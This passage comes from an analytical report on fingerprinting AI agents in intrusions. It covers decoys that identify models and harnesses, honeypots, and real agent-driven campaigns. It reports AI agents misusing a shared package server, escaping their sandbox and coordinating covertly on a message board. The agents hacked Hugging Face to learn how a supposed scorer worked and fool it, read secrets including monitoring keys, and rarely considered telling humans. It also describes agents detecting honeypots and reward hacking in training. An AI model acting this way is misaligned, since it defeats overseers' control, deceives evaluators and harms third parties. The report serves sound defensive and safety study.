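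The 77% figure is also surprisingly high, given that the classifier recognized the same six models from style an average of 53% of the time in the main evaluation. The later test used a single task, and the classifier had already seen every model, harness and task in it, but the main evaluation's easiest setting had most of the same advantages. The comparison between 81% and 77% still seems fair, since the two sets of runs differed only in the instruction to lie, but it would be a mistake to expect 77% accuracy in a real attack.

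Other research found writing style less reliable for identifying models. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4o and five other older models, which they told to claim to be GPT-4o. A style-based classifier was right 29.6% of the time overall and identified the five impostors 12% to 24% of the time. Random guessing among the six models would be right 17% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that their agents mainly filled in strictly structured fields, whereas the decoys in *Say Shibboleth* required whole paragraphs.

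Zhao and colleagues had much more success using agents' mistakes. They asked each agent to copy awkward strings of characters exactly into a tool. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, so they tend to make different copying errors. When the tool rejected a malformed string, the researchers recorded how the agent tried to fix it. For example, a smaller Llama model often repeated the same failed fix, while a larger Llama model found one that worked.

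With 50 such strings, this method identified the model 96% of the time, despite the false identities. Its accuracy was 93% with ten strings and 65% with one. When the researchers counted the repairs but ignored their order, accuracy dropped to 77%.

This method does not transfer directly to an intrusion, because the researchers gave the agents their instructions. But a decoy could require an identifier that is hard to copy, reject faulty copies and record each new attempt. If agents repair errors in characteristic ways even when they lie about their names, their responses to error messages may identify them better than their prose does.

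### Signs of the harness

The harness influences what an agent writes much less than the model does. Agents often declare their harness, and the declaration was right in 85% of runs on the A2A decoy and 81% on the SSH decoy. The researchers built a fourth decoy that tests how the software behaves, to identify the harness without relying on its name.

This decoy poses as a system for updating a group of machines, and its last update has failed. Its log contains three credentials, any of which lets an agent in. Some harnesses hide part of a password or key before the model reads it, and they differ in which kinds of credentials they hide this way.

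| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Two-part access token | Hidden | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Three-part access token | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | Shown |

If an agent logs in with the complete two-part token, it is probably not running in Hermes Agent. If it uses the complete three-part token, only OpenCode and Claude Code remain as candidates. Sometimes an agent tries to log in with a shortened credential, which is even more revealing because Hermes Agent and OpenClaw shorten credentials in visibly different ways.

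Checking whether credentials are hidden can't separate OpenCode from Claude Code, since neither hides them. The decoy therefore also tests time limits by delaying its answer to one request for 150 seconds, a wait the agent has no reason to expect. Some harnesses stop a command that takes too long, while others leave it running and let the model do other work. The decoy records when the connection closes and whether other requests arrive in the meantime.

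The decoy also tests whether the harness runs calls in parallel. The agent has to check several failed machines before it retries the update, and a model will often request all the checks at once. Some harnesses run them together, so the requests overlap when they reach the decoy, while others run them one at a time.

Each of these results leaves a set of possible harnesses, and the researchers keep only those that appear in every set. They worked out the expected behavior from the source code of about 20 harnesses, so they can sometimes identify a harness that has never attacked the decoy. But a software update could change that behavior, so someone has to keep the rules current.

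#### How well the harness test works

The researchers named the right harness in 92% of runs. The published percentages are consistent with 66 correct answers in 72 runs, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 96% if the runs were independent.

The evidence was stronger in some of these runs than in others. A model can produce some of the same signs as the harness, for example by setting its own time limit or writing a script that performs several checks at once. The researchers therefore distinguish strict readings, which depend only on the harness, from leans, which the model could have influenced. Strict readings gave an answer in 44% of runs and were never wrong. Leans gave the right answer in another 47% and the wrong answer in three runs. In three more runs, the agent made too few requests for either kind of reading.

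Claude Opus 5 was paired only with Claude Code, which is a problem for these results, especially because leans settled 59% of the Claude Code runs. If Opus 5 has a particular way of requesting checks, the decoy may have identified the model rather than the harness.

The same pairing affects the results for models. The combined method identified Opus 5 correctly 95% of the time, but the test on unfamiliar harnesses left Opus 5 out because it used only the other three harnesses. The study therefore doesn't show how recognizable Opus 5 would be in OpenCode. Running Opus 5 in OpenCode and a few other models in Claude Code would answer both questions.

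### Models outside the reference set

All of these accuracy figures apply only when the attacker is using a model the defender already knows. New models come out every few weeks, and attackers can modify open-weight models, so the attacker's model will often be one the defender doesn't know.

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents small programming tasks and identified the model from how it checked its work, recovered from failures and dealt with conflicting requirements. They picked the right model out of 24 known ones 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. When they added unknown models from the same families, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each class, was only about 80%. They also chose the tasks, which a defender facing an attacker can't do.

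Lugoloobi and colleagues had even more trouble recognizing when a model was unknown. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen unknown model as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best score was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of four sets of tasks, even though it was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training. When it was left out, it apparently looked like one of the known models. A classifier that identifies known models accurately may therefore still fail to notice a new one.

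The text classifier in *Say Shibboleth* has the same weakness. The paper calls it open-set because new models are easy to add, but the published rule always picks the closest template, however distant. The classifier could fairly easily be changed to return "unknown" below a minimum similarity, but the researchers would then have to measure how often this rejects models it knows.

A declared name doesn't have this limitation, because an agent can name a model that the defender has never seen. This may have happened in the researchers' small live deployment, in which they put some of their decoys on the internet and recorded real attack attempts. They attributed one attempt to DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which had been part of their tests. The text classifier could not have identified the model without a template for it, so the name presumably came from the agent.

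The live result is encouraging because it shows that real attackers will use these decoys and may reveal something about their software. But the researchers had no log from the attacker's side to confirm the identification. They describe such findings as sparse and give no count of attacks or correct identifications, so the deployment does not measure accuracy. They plan a larger network of honeypots to track which models and harnesses attackers use over time.

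### Telling an agent from a person

Naming a model for an attack does not show that an agent carried it out. The text classifier in *Say Shibboleth* chooses only among models, so it would name one even for text written by a human. If 1,000 intruders write something on a decoy in a month and only 50 are agents, the classifier would name a model for all 1,000, and at least 950 of those names would be wrong.

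Even a correct match would not prove that the model carried out the attack, because a human intruder can ask a chatbot to write the risk assessment. The harness tests may provide better evidence. A person who reads the decoy's log directly sees all three credentials in full. If an intruder submits one shortened the way Hermes Agent shortens it, the intruder was probably using Hermes Agent. But many agents would log in with a complete credential, as a person would, so a complete credential is only weak evidence of a human intruder.

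Studies have compared browser agents, which use websites on a person's behalf, with humans. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browser agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while the internet company Cloudflare's bot detection system caught one. Browser details were less useful because several agents shared them.

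*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined behavior on the page with the timing and technical details of the connection. On the study's test website, a classifier separated six agents, human visitors and conventional web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have distinguished those three by their software.

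Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) distinguished six web agents from humans and from each other in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. They found that stealth features often made the agents easier to detect.

The model inside a browser agent is much harder to identify when the harness is unfamiliar. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared six models in two harnesses. Their classifier had an F1 score of about 0.8 when they trained and tested it on the same harness, but only 0.10 to 0.21 on the other harness, which is about chance level. Training on both restored the score to 0.74 to 0.81. The text classifier in *Say Shibboleth* lost at most four percentage points on an unfamiliar harness. This difference makes sense because a harness determines which actions a browser agent can take and how it receives the page, but has little effect on how the model phrases a paragraph.

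The browser research also provides some evidence that agents can be recognized by their timing, which was the strongest clue Lugoloobi and colleagues found. Random delays between actions made their classifier much less accurate, but it regained most of its accuracy after they retrained it on delayed sessions, partly by relying more on what the agents clicked. Some of the timing differences may come from the computers rather than the models, since the researchers ran some models on their own hardware and reached others through outside services. They got good results with different software for running the models, but did not vary the hardware or its location.

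They also assumed that the website already knew its visitor was an agent. A website could first use another method to separate agents from people, but errors at either step would reduce the share of agents whose model it identified correctly. If the first step caught 90% of agents and the second identified the right model for 80% of those, the website would identify the right model for 72% of the agents that visited.

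Many of the clues in these studies would be missing from an ordinary intrusion. For example, an agent that logs in to a file server produces no mouse movements or scrolling. Its connection details may not help either. In the run where Kimi K3 reused its documents, every request came from curl, a standard command-line program that people and scripts also use.

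## Comparing laboratory traces with real intrusions

A trace from a practice network helps defenders only if real attacks leave it too. Three real campaigns by AI agents are documented well enough to check this at least partly. The comparison is difficult mainly because trials record what defenders can see on the target network, while almost everything investigators have published about these campaigns comes from the model provider or the attackers' own files.

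### Three campaigns and who found them

Anthropic detected the first campaign in mid-September 2025, from activity on its own service. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The operators chose the targets, claimed to be security testers, and had groups of Claude Code agents carry out the attack as a series of small tasks.

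Anthropic estimates from patterns in the account activity that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the campaign sustained several operations per second, too many for a person to direct one by one. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time is at most about 14% in both examples, which fits the overall estimate.

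However, Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude. Its report describes what the agents did inside the victims' networks, such as trying stolen passwords on one system after another, but it includes no log entries, addresses or files that another company could search for. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK. Defenders can learn from that entry what the agents did, but they still have to work out what that activity would look like in their own telemetry.

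Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the second campaign in July 2026, after a mistake exposed it. A Chinese-speaking attacker was using Telegram messages to direct an agent that ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent. In response to one message, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which opened the whole folder to the internet. Unit 42 found session logs, tool settings, keys, target lists and the attacker's command history there.

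In one session, on May 7, the agent chose its own targets. It looked at 84 installations of a workflow program and decided that it probably couldn't break into any of them. It then searched for recent flaws in other products and settled on a program with more than 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, contacted roughly 40 to check which version they ran, and found three running a vulnerable version. The settings on all three blocked the attack, as did those on the 50 or more installations it scanned next.

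Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That seems to give the agent too much credit, since an ordinary script can also check 40 version numbers in minutes. It is more interesting that the agent abandoned one product and looked for a better one. None of its break-in attempts in the recovered logs succeeded. The attacker's confirmed successes, which were data theft from three organizations and control of 11 servers, all came from manual work.

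Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had separately flagged and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. Unit 42 published excerpts from the agent's session, the attacker's settings and a list of the flaws the attacker tried to exploit, but no logs from any victim.

The third campaign targeted Taiwan's government. On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that it had found an online archive of the attackers' files. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the archive held nearly 1,400 files. The agents, which ran in Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, took more than 2,500 personnel records, then searched government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses in parallel. Dream counted up to eight agents at once, in 12 waves, according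 to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream declined to share the archive with Reuters, so outsiders can't check Dream's account.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave a slightly different account the day after Dream's report, saying that its own monitoring units had detected the attack in July and that it had issued warnings from July 20. The ministry made this statement after the *Financial Times* had covered the attack, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), so it is unclear from the public record who noticed the attack first.

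The ministry also described a mix of manual work and AI agents, while Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". Both descriptions could be honest, because an archive of the agents' files would contain everything the agents did and perhaps very little of what people did by hand.

The closest thing to a victim's account of any of the three campaigns is a short passage in the July issue of *資通安全網路月報* (2026), the monthly security bulletin of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. It reports that attackers used OpenClaw and Hermes Agent against government websites, that data leaked from a cloud service, and that some of the attacks exploited well-known types of website flaws. It doesn't explain how the ministry identified the two harnesses. If officials identified them from the government's own logs, that would be important evidence that a victim can recognize a harness without a special decoy.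 But they may have learned the names from the attackers' files instead.

### What the provider sees and what the victim sees

The provider and the victim see different parts of the same attack. The table sorts some traces from these campaigns, assuming the harness runs outside the victim's network.

| Trace | Model provider | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the agent sends requests to the model | Visible | Not visible |
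| How much the agent reads compared with what it writes | Visible | Not visible |
| The operators' claim to be security testers | Visible | Not visible |
| Stolen passwords tried on one system after another | Visible as commands and results | Visible in login records |
| A new account that lets the attacker return | Visible as a command | Visible in account records |
| Attacks that people carry out by hand | Not visible | Visible |

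A victim can't use Anthropic's strongest evidence that an agent was at work, which is in the first two rows. Even the campaign's speed is hard to turn into a sign a victim could look for. If the agents carry out three operations per second, spread evenly over 30 targets, each target receives one operation every ten seconds, which is not an unusual pace for a person. But one of those operations might be a scan that opens thousands of connections within a minute. The victim could see much less activity than the provider, or much more.

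Irregular argues that the individual steps of the 2025 campaign looked to the provider like someone testing the security of their own systems, and to the target like the work of a busy internal engineer. Anthropic's account supports the first claim. The second is plausible but remains a guess until a victim publishes logs.

The organizations in the Unit 42 case probably saw even less. Most of the roughly 40 that the agent contacted may have received only one or two requests for a program's version, which nobody would investigate. Taiwan's government collected 73,650 security reports from its agencies in July 2026, and more than half of those it could classify concerned attempts to gather information, mainly by scanning, probing and deceiving staff. Scanning that stands out on a quiet practice network would go unnoticed among these attempts.

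An attacker's exposed workspace gives a third, very detailed view of an intrusion. Like the agent's log in a trial, it can contain the agent's commands, their output and the model's reasoning, and it has to be matched with the target's log. Taiwan's government and Dream may between them hold both the workspace and the target's log for one real intrusion. If they compared the two, they could measure how much of the attack was visible in the target's log.

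Victim-side evidence does exist elsewhere, but the Sophos case is a single intrusion and LAMEHUG was not a full agent.

### Honeypots as a source of real attacks

Honeypots could fill this gap because they record real attackers from the target's side. The main difficulty is telling which visitors are agents.

In 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, made an early attempt to detect AI agents among real attackers. It put decoy servers online that accepted remote logins through SSH and contained text addressed to language models. A script would ignore this text, but an agent might follow the instructions in it. According to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Palisade calls a visitor a potential agent if it follows the instructions, and a confirmed agent only if the timing of its answers also suggests a model.

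Palisade Research's honeypot has recorded very few potential or confirmed AI agents. The project's first report, *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), counted six potential agents in about 800,000 attacks. After three months, the total was seven potential agents and one confirmed agent in 7.6 million interactions. By June 2026, the project's dashboard showed 14 potential and three confirmed agents in 16.6 million interactions.

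Between the last two counts, Palisade found seven more potential agents in about nine million interactions, or 0.8 per million, compared with 0.9 per million in the first three months. On this measure, attacks by agents had not become more common, even though agents had become far more capable and spies and criminals had begun to use them.

A better explanation for Palisade's low figures is that its test for agents stopped working. The agents in *Say Shibboleth* recognized a well-known prompt injection as manipulation, and Palisade's first test relies on the same technique. The timing test may also have become less reliable, since a model that reasons for half a minute before each command is no faster than a person. Palisade's figures are therefore a minimum, and they are weak evidence that agents are rare. They also compare a count of agents with a count of interactions, and one agent can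 account for many interactions.

Researchers have used later honeypots to look for other signs. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* summarizes a researcher's experiment with a decoy website, which received 58 suspicious requests in 19 minutes. The visitor switched between several tools, took fake passwords from comments in the page's code, and changed strategy partway through. The requests came in bursts, which fits the timing predicted for agents. But they arrived through a single exit point of Tor, an anonymity network whose exit points many people share, so more than one visitor might have sent them. A skilled person with a few scripts could also have produced them.

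Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a network of decoys that imitate AI services. The security company recorded nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on them, which is a count of attempts, not agents. It also found attackers using hijacked AI services to run agents against other organizations. A decoy that poses as a model provider is unusual in that it can receive the same kind of requests that Anthropic saw in 2025. Combined with records from the organizations under attack, the decoy's records could show both an agent's requests to the model and its activity on the target's systems during a real intrusion. The decoy's operator would have to avoid helping the attack.

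#### How well agents recognize decoys

A honeypot is useful only while attackers think it is a real system. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested whether agents could recognize three popular open-source honeypots. It ran three open-weight models in two versions of an agent. Both versions had the same tools and faced the same networks, but only one was prompted with a list of known signs of a decoy. Agents with the list recognized 97% of the decoys and mistook real services for decoys only 0.7% of the time. Agents without it recognized 19% of the decoys.

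The only real service in the test was an SSH server, which makes the 97% less impressive. The web and industrial services made up 864 of the 1,008 cases and were always decoys when they were present, so an agent that called every one of them a decoy would have scored perfectly on those cases. On SSH, where the agents had to tell decoys from a real server, the list raised recognition from 68% to 98%.

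That is still a large improvement, and the 68% is arguably more worrying for anyone running an SSH honeypot, because those agents had no list. But the harness seems to matter a great deal. The same three models recognized only 6% of the SSH decoys in one other harness and 16% in another, though many runs in the 6% harness ended without a verdict.

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* points out that an agent can abandon a suspected decoy and save its resources for genuine machines. Honeypot data will therefore overrepresent agents that don't check for decoys. If agents that do check also behave differently once inside a network, a detection rule built from honeypot data may miss them.

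But an agent can suspect decoys in general and still fall for one. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested ARTEX, an attack harness that criminals and spies were using in real intrusions within weeks of its release in July 2026. Although ARTEX was told to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, it reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly labeled something else as a decoy.

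Roh and colleagues also tried a different arrangement, in which the agent starts by attacking a real web application. Once its behavior reveals it, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy. In about half of the ARTEX runs with this defense, the attack worked on the copy while the real application stayed intact. They built this as a defense and tested it only in a laboratory, but it might also be a good way to collect data on live attackers, who would have chosen a real target and so have less reason to leave.

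### Where the laboratory and the field agree

The next table compares the trials with the real cases on five points. The laboratory column comes mainly from the two studies by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and their colleagues.

| | Practice networks | Real intrusions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mostly standard attack tools, with new programs when those failed | Mostly public tools and attack code, but nearly 80 new malware modules in the Sophos case | Largely agree |
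| Noise | Thousands of alerts, and more than 80,000 password guesses in one run | No victim has published a count of alerts | Cannot be compared |
| Speed | Control of a whole Windows domain in 84 minutes at the fastest | One to four hours to get into a target in Anthropic's example, and four days for the Taiwan campaign | Similar scale, but different tasks |
| Errors | Repeated scans, and fake secrets reported as real | Passwords that did not work, and a file server that exposed the attacker | Agree |
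| Concealment | Agents told to be stealthy still set off alerts | Operators hid from model providers and deleted files | Seem to clash |

The agreement on tools is the most convincing because it rests on independent kinds of evidence. Anthropic saw the tools in its account data, Unit 42 found them in an attacker's files, and Taiwan's ministry reported attacks on well-known types of flaws. All three findings suggest that existing detection rules for common attack tools will also catch many agents.

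Agents on the enterprise range usually took over the defender's own management tool, but the public accounts of the three real campaigns describe nothing similar. The nearest parallel is that Claude tried stolen passwords on many of its victims' systems, including their logging systems. The takeovers on the range may have happened because it used default passwords, or perhaps nobody with access to a victim's logs has reported whether such takeovers occurred.

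Agents in both laboratory trials and real intrusions treated false information as true, and these mistakes could help defenders. If an agent wrongly identifies a password and tries to use it, the target will record a failed login. A series of failed logins with passwords that were never valid might be a useful signal, although a single one isn't. But in the 2025 campaign, human operators reviewed stolen passwords before Claude used them to move further into a network, so a trial without operators may overstate how many of an agent's errors appear in the target's logs.

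The two columns seem to conflict on concealment, probably only because they describe hiding from different people. The researchers told their agents to hide from the network's defenders. In the 2025 campaign, the operators disguised the work so that Claude would cooperate and Anthropic would not notice. The attacker in the Unit 42 case sent requests for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a third-party service that made them harder to trace, and deleted attack files after using them. These measures don't make an attack harder to detect on the victim's network. The main exception is that the same attacker, working manually, used other addresses as cover when returning to a government target in Malaysia.

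Researchers could make the comparison much more precise by running trials with the harnesses that real attackers use. *Say Shibboleth* already includes Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and Roh and colleagues used ARTEX unmodified. A researcher could run the same harness and model that appear in an attacker's exposed files, give the agent a similar task, and record everything the target sees. The victims of the real campaign could then search their old logs for the same traces. Finding them would be much stronger evidence than a general resemblance between laboratory and real intrusions.

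### Attacks that nobody noticed

A deeper problem with comparing trials to known attacks is that known attacks are only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions in a year, half of them noisy and half quiet. If investigators notice 40% of the noisy ones and 2% of the quiet ones, they will find 20 noisy intrusions and one quiet one. About 95% of the known cases will be noisy, so a researcher might conclude that trials with noisy agents are realistic.

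Noise on the victim's network is only one way a case can be discovered. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its commercial model, which it monitors for misuse. Unit 42 and Dream found theirs because attackers left files where outsiders could read them. Trend Micro, another security company, describes a group that used an AI agent to help compromise six government bodies in Mexico around the end of 2025. Much of what the company knows about the case comes from the attackers' leaked conversations.

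The public record mostly covers attackers who use monitored services or are careless with their own files. It contains very little about attackers who run an open-weight model on private hardware and keep the agent's records secure. This bias affects some rows of the table more than others. Careful attackers might well use the same public scanning tools as careless ones, so the finding on tools could hold for both. The finding on concealment is much less likely to hold for both, because attackers who conceal themselves well are the ones missing from the data.

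Publishing traces helps people find more cases, but mostly of the same kind. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes what happened after researchers reported on AI agents that had been posting on public websites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave their data to his own agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours of the report's release, he was sharing sites that it hadn't mentioned. The volunteer group he belongs to has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though many of the finds are unconfirmed. People had missed this activity before the report because they didn't know what to look for, and the same search would still miss agents that used different names and phrases. These agents were posting and not breaking into systems, but the same applies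 to traces of intrusions.

Investigators could estimate how much they are missing by comparing independent lists of cases. If model providers detect *a* campaigns, other investigators find *b*, and *m* campaigns appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

For example, if providers detect 40 campaigns, others find 20, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80. Investigators would know about 50 of these, leaving 30 undetected. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. It probably does, because an attacker who is careless with accounts may be careless with files too. The true total would then be higher than the estimate.

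OpenAI and Unit 42 found the same campaign, but one such overlap is far too few for a calculation. To find more, providers and security companies would have to compare their cases, including unpublished ones.

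## Trials that reached real systems

The public evidence on those three campaigns comes mostly from one side of each attack. An intrusion in July 2026 is better documented. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI has the agents' logs, Hugging Face has its own records, and outside investigators have examined part of the evidence.

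Like a medical case report, a detailed account of one such escape can prove that escapes happen and suggest why, but it can't show how often.

### What OpenAI was testing

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the evaluation without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

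Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off software environment, without a direct internet connection. Agents often need extra software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server that supplied approved packages. The isolation depended heavily on this server, which many agents shared. The server could fetch material from the internet, and its users could see traces of one another's activity. Agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to reach the internet.

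### Who noticed, and when

Agents had been misusing the package store for weeks before the attack. On May 12, during a training run, one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. OpenAI had several chances to recognize that the misuse was escalating.

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
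|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the store to communicate |
| June 27 | An alert showed scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the store's collapse under the agents' traffic | Staff found that agents had administrator access, rebuilt the store, and let cyber evaluations resume on July 7 |
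| About July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It locked the agents out and published a notice on July 16 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual account activity linked to OpenAI's package store | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files | The two companies realized that they were investigating the same attack |

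The July 5 response came closest to preventing the attack. Staff removed the shared password and blocked the flaw that had given agents control of the store. But the agents kept looking for ways around the repairs. They were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, within about a day of the restart, and had a new message board running that afternoon. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, although the staff who investigated the June alert had already found it.

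On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face access keys that users had exposed online. Early the next morning, agents got one of the company's servers to leak internal data, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on it. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

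Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days of the first break-in, while OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) lists among its main takeaways that OpenAI did not know about the attack. After Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this inquiry to July 17, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16.

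Two days is also slow for an attack that took half a day to spread. The break-in happened over a weekend, and one improvement listed in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that weekend cover had been part of the problem.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Its staff had also received useful alerts in June and early July but allowed the evaluations to continue.

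### What the agents wanted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behavior. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, almost all from July 7 to 13.

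OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, all supposedly isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 had communicated through the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. An agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A later agent with a larger budget took over as a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

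The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed scorer worked so that they could fool it.

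OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find solutions online. METR's data are consistent with both explanations. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model made these classifications and METR did not check them in detail, so the exact split is uncertain.

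The agents' instructions limited them to the intended flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Ethical concerns occasionally stopped an agent. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did so.

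Several commenters on the LessWrong version of METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had set the dates and questions and could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and caught it describing a malicious act too charitably.

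To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The number of agents involved is therefore fairly reliable, but claims about why the agents acted are less so because they depend more on an AI model's judgment.

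### Other escapes

The Hugging Face attack was one of several cases in 2026 in which agents went beyond the systems researchers had set up for them. The table lists three others, including the AISI evaluation with the faulty prompt.

| Environment | Fault | Systems reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, May | A controlled web service let agents change outside sites as well as read them | Hugging Face, through keys that its users had exposed | Agents created projects on the site, and OpenAI has found no link to the July attack |
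| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July 19 | Machines had a publicly known flaw, and earlier agents had left stolen keys behind | OpenAI's own research computers and cloud services | Agents read 956 stored secrets and may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet |
| AISI cyber evaluation, July | A prompt made the task appear unsolvable, and agents had internet access | Public websites | An agent left messages and accounts that later agents used |

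The July 19 intrusion is the most worrying of the three for anyone who runs trials. The 956 secrets included access keys for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an agent might have been able to interfere with the system meant to detect it. Agents also took over parts of the evaluation. At 17:34 UTC, one agent captured the flag for its original task, three minutes before staff began shutting the runs down.

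Some of the agents in that intrusion ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator access to the package store using material that earlier agents had left there. Cleaning up between runs therefore keeps the runs statistically independent and also prevents an agent from using a predecessor's stolen keys to continue where the predecessor stopped.

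The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has disclosed cases similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more incidents of misbehavior across the major AI companies. Incident counts are hard to interpret without the number of runs, and companies that search their logs more carefully will find more incidents.

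### A faulty test or a misaligned model

One explanation of the July attack is that the test was mostly to blame. OpenAI gave a huge number of agents a shared server with a route to the internet, switched off its usual safeguards, and assigned some of them impossible tasks. It describes the result as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Part of this difference may arise because agents worked longer on hard tasks and so had more time to find the board.

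The true number of impossible tasks may be higher. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's designers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If that is right, models must have passed at least about 70 tasks in some unintended way. They could do so because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained its flag.

In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software harness of its commercial products.

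The other explanation is that the models had learned to pursue a good score by means they knew were forbidden. OpenAI's review of their training supports this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Over one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch.

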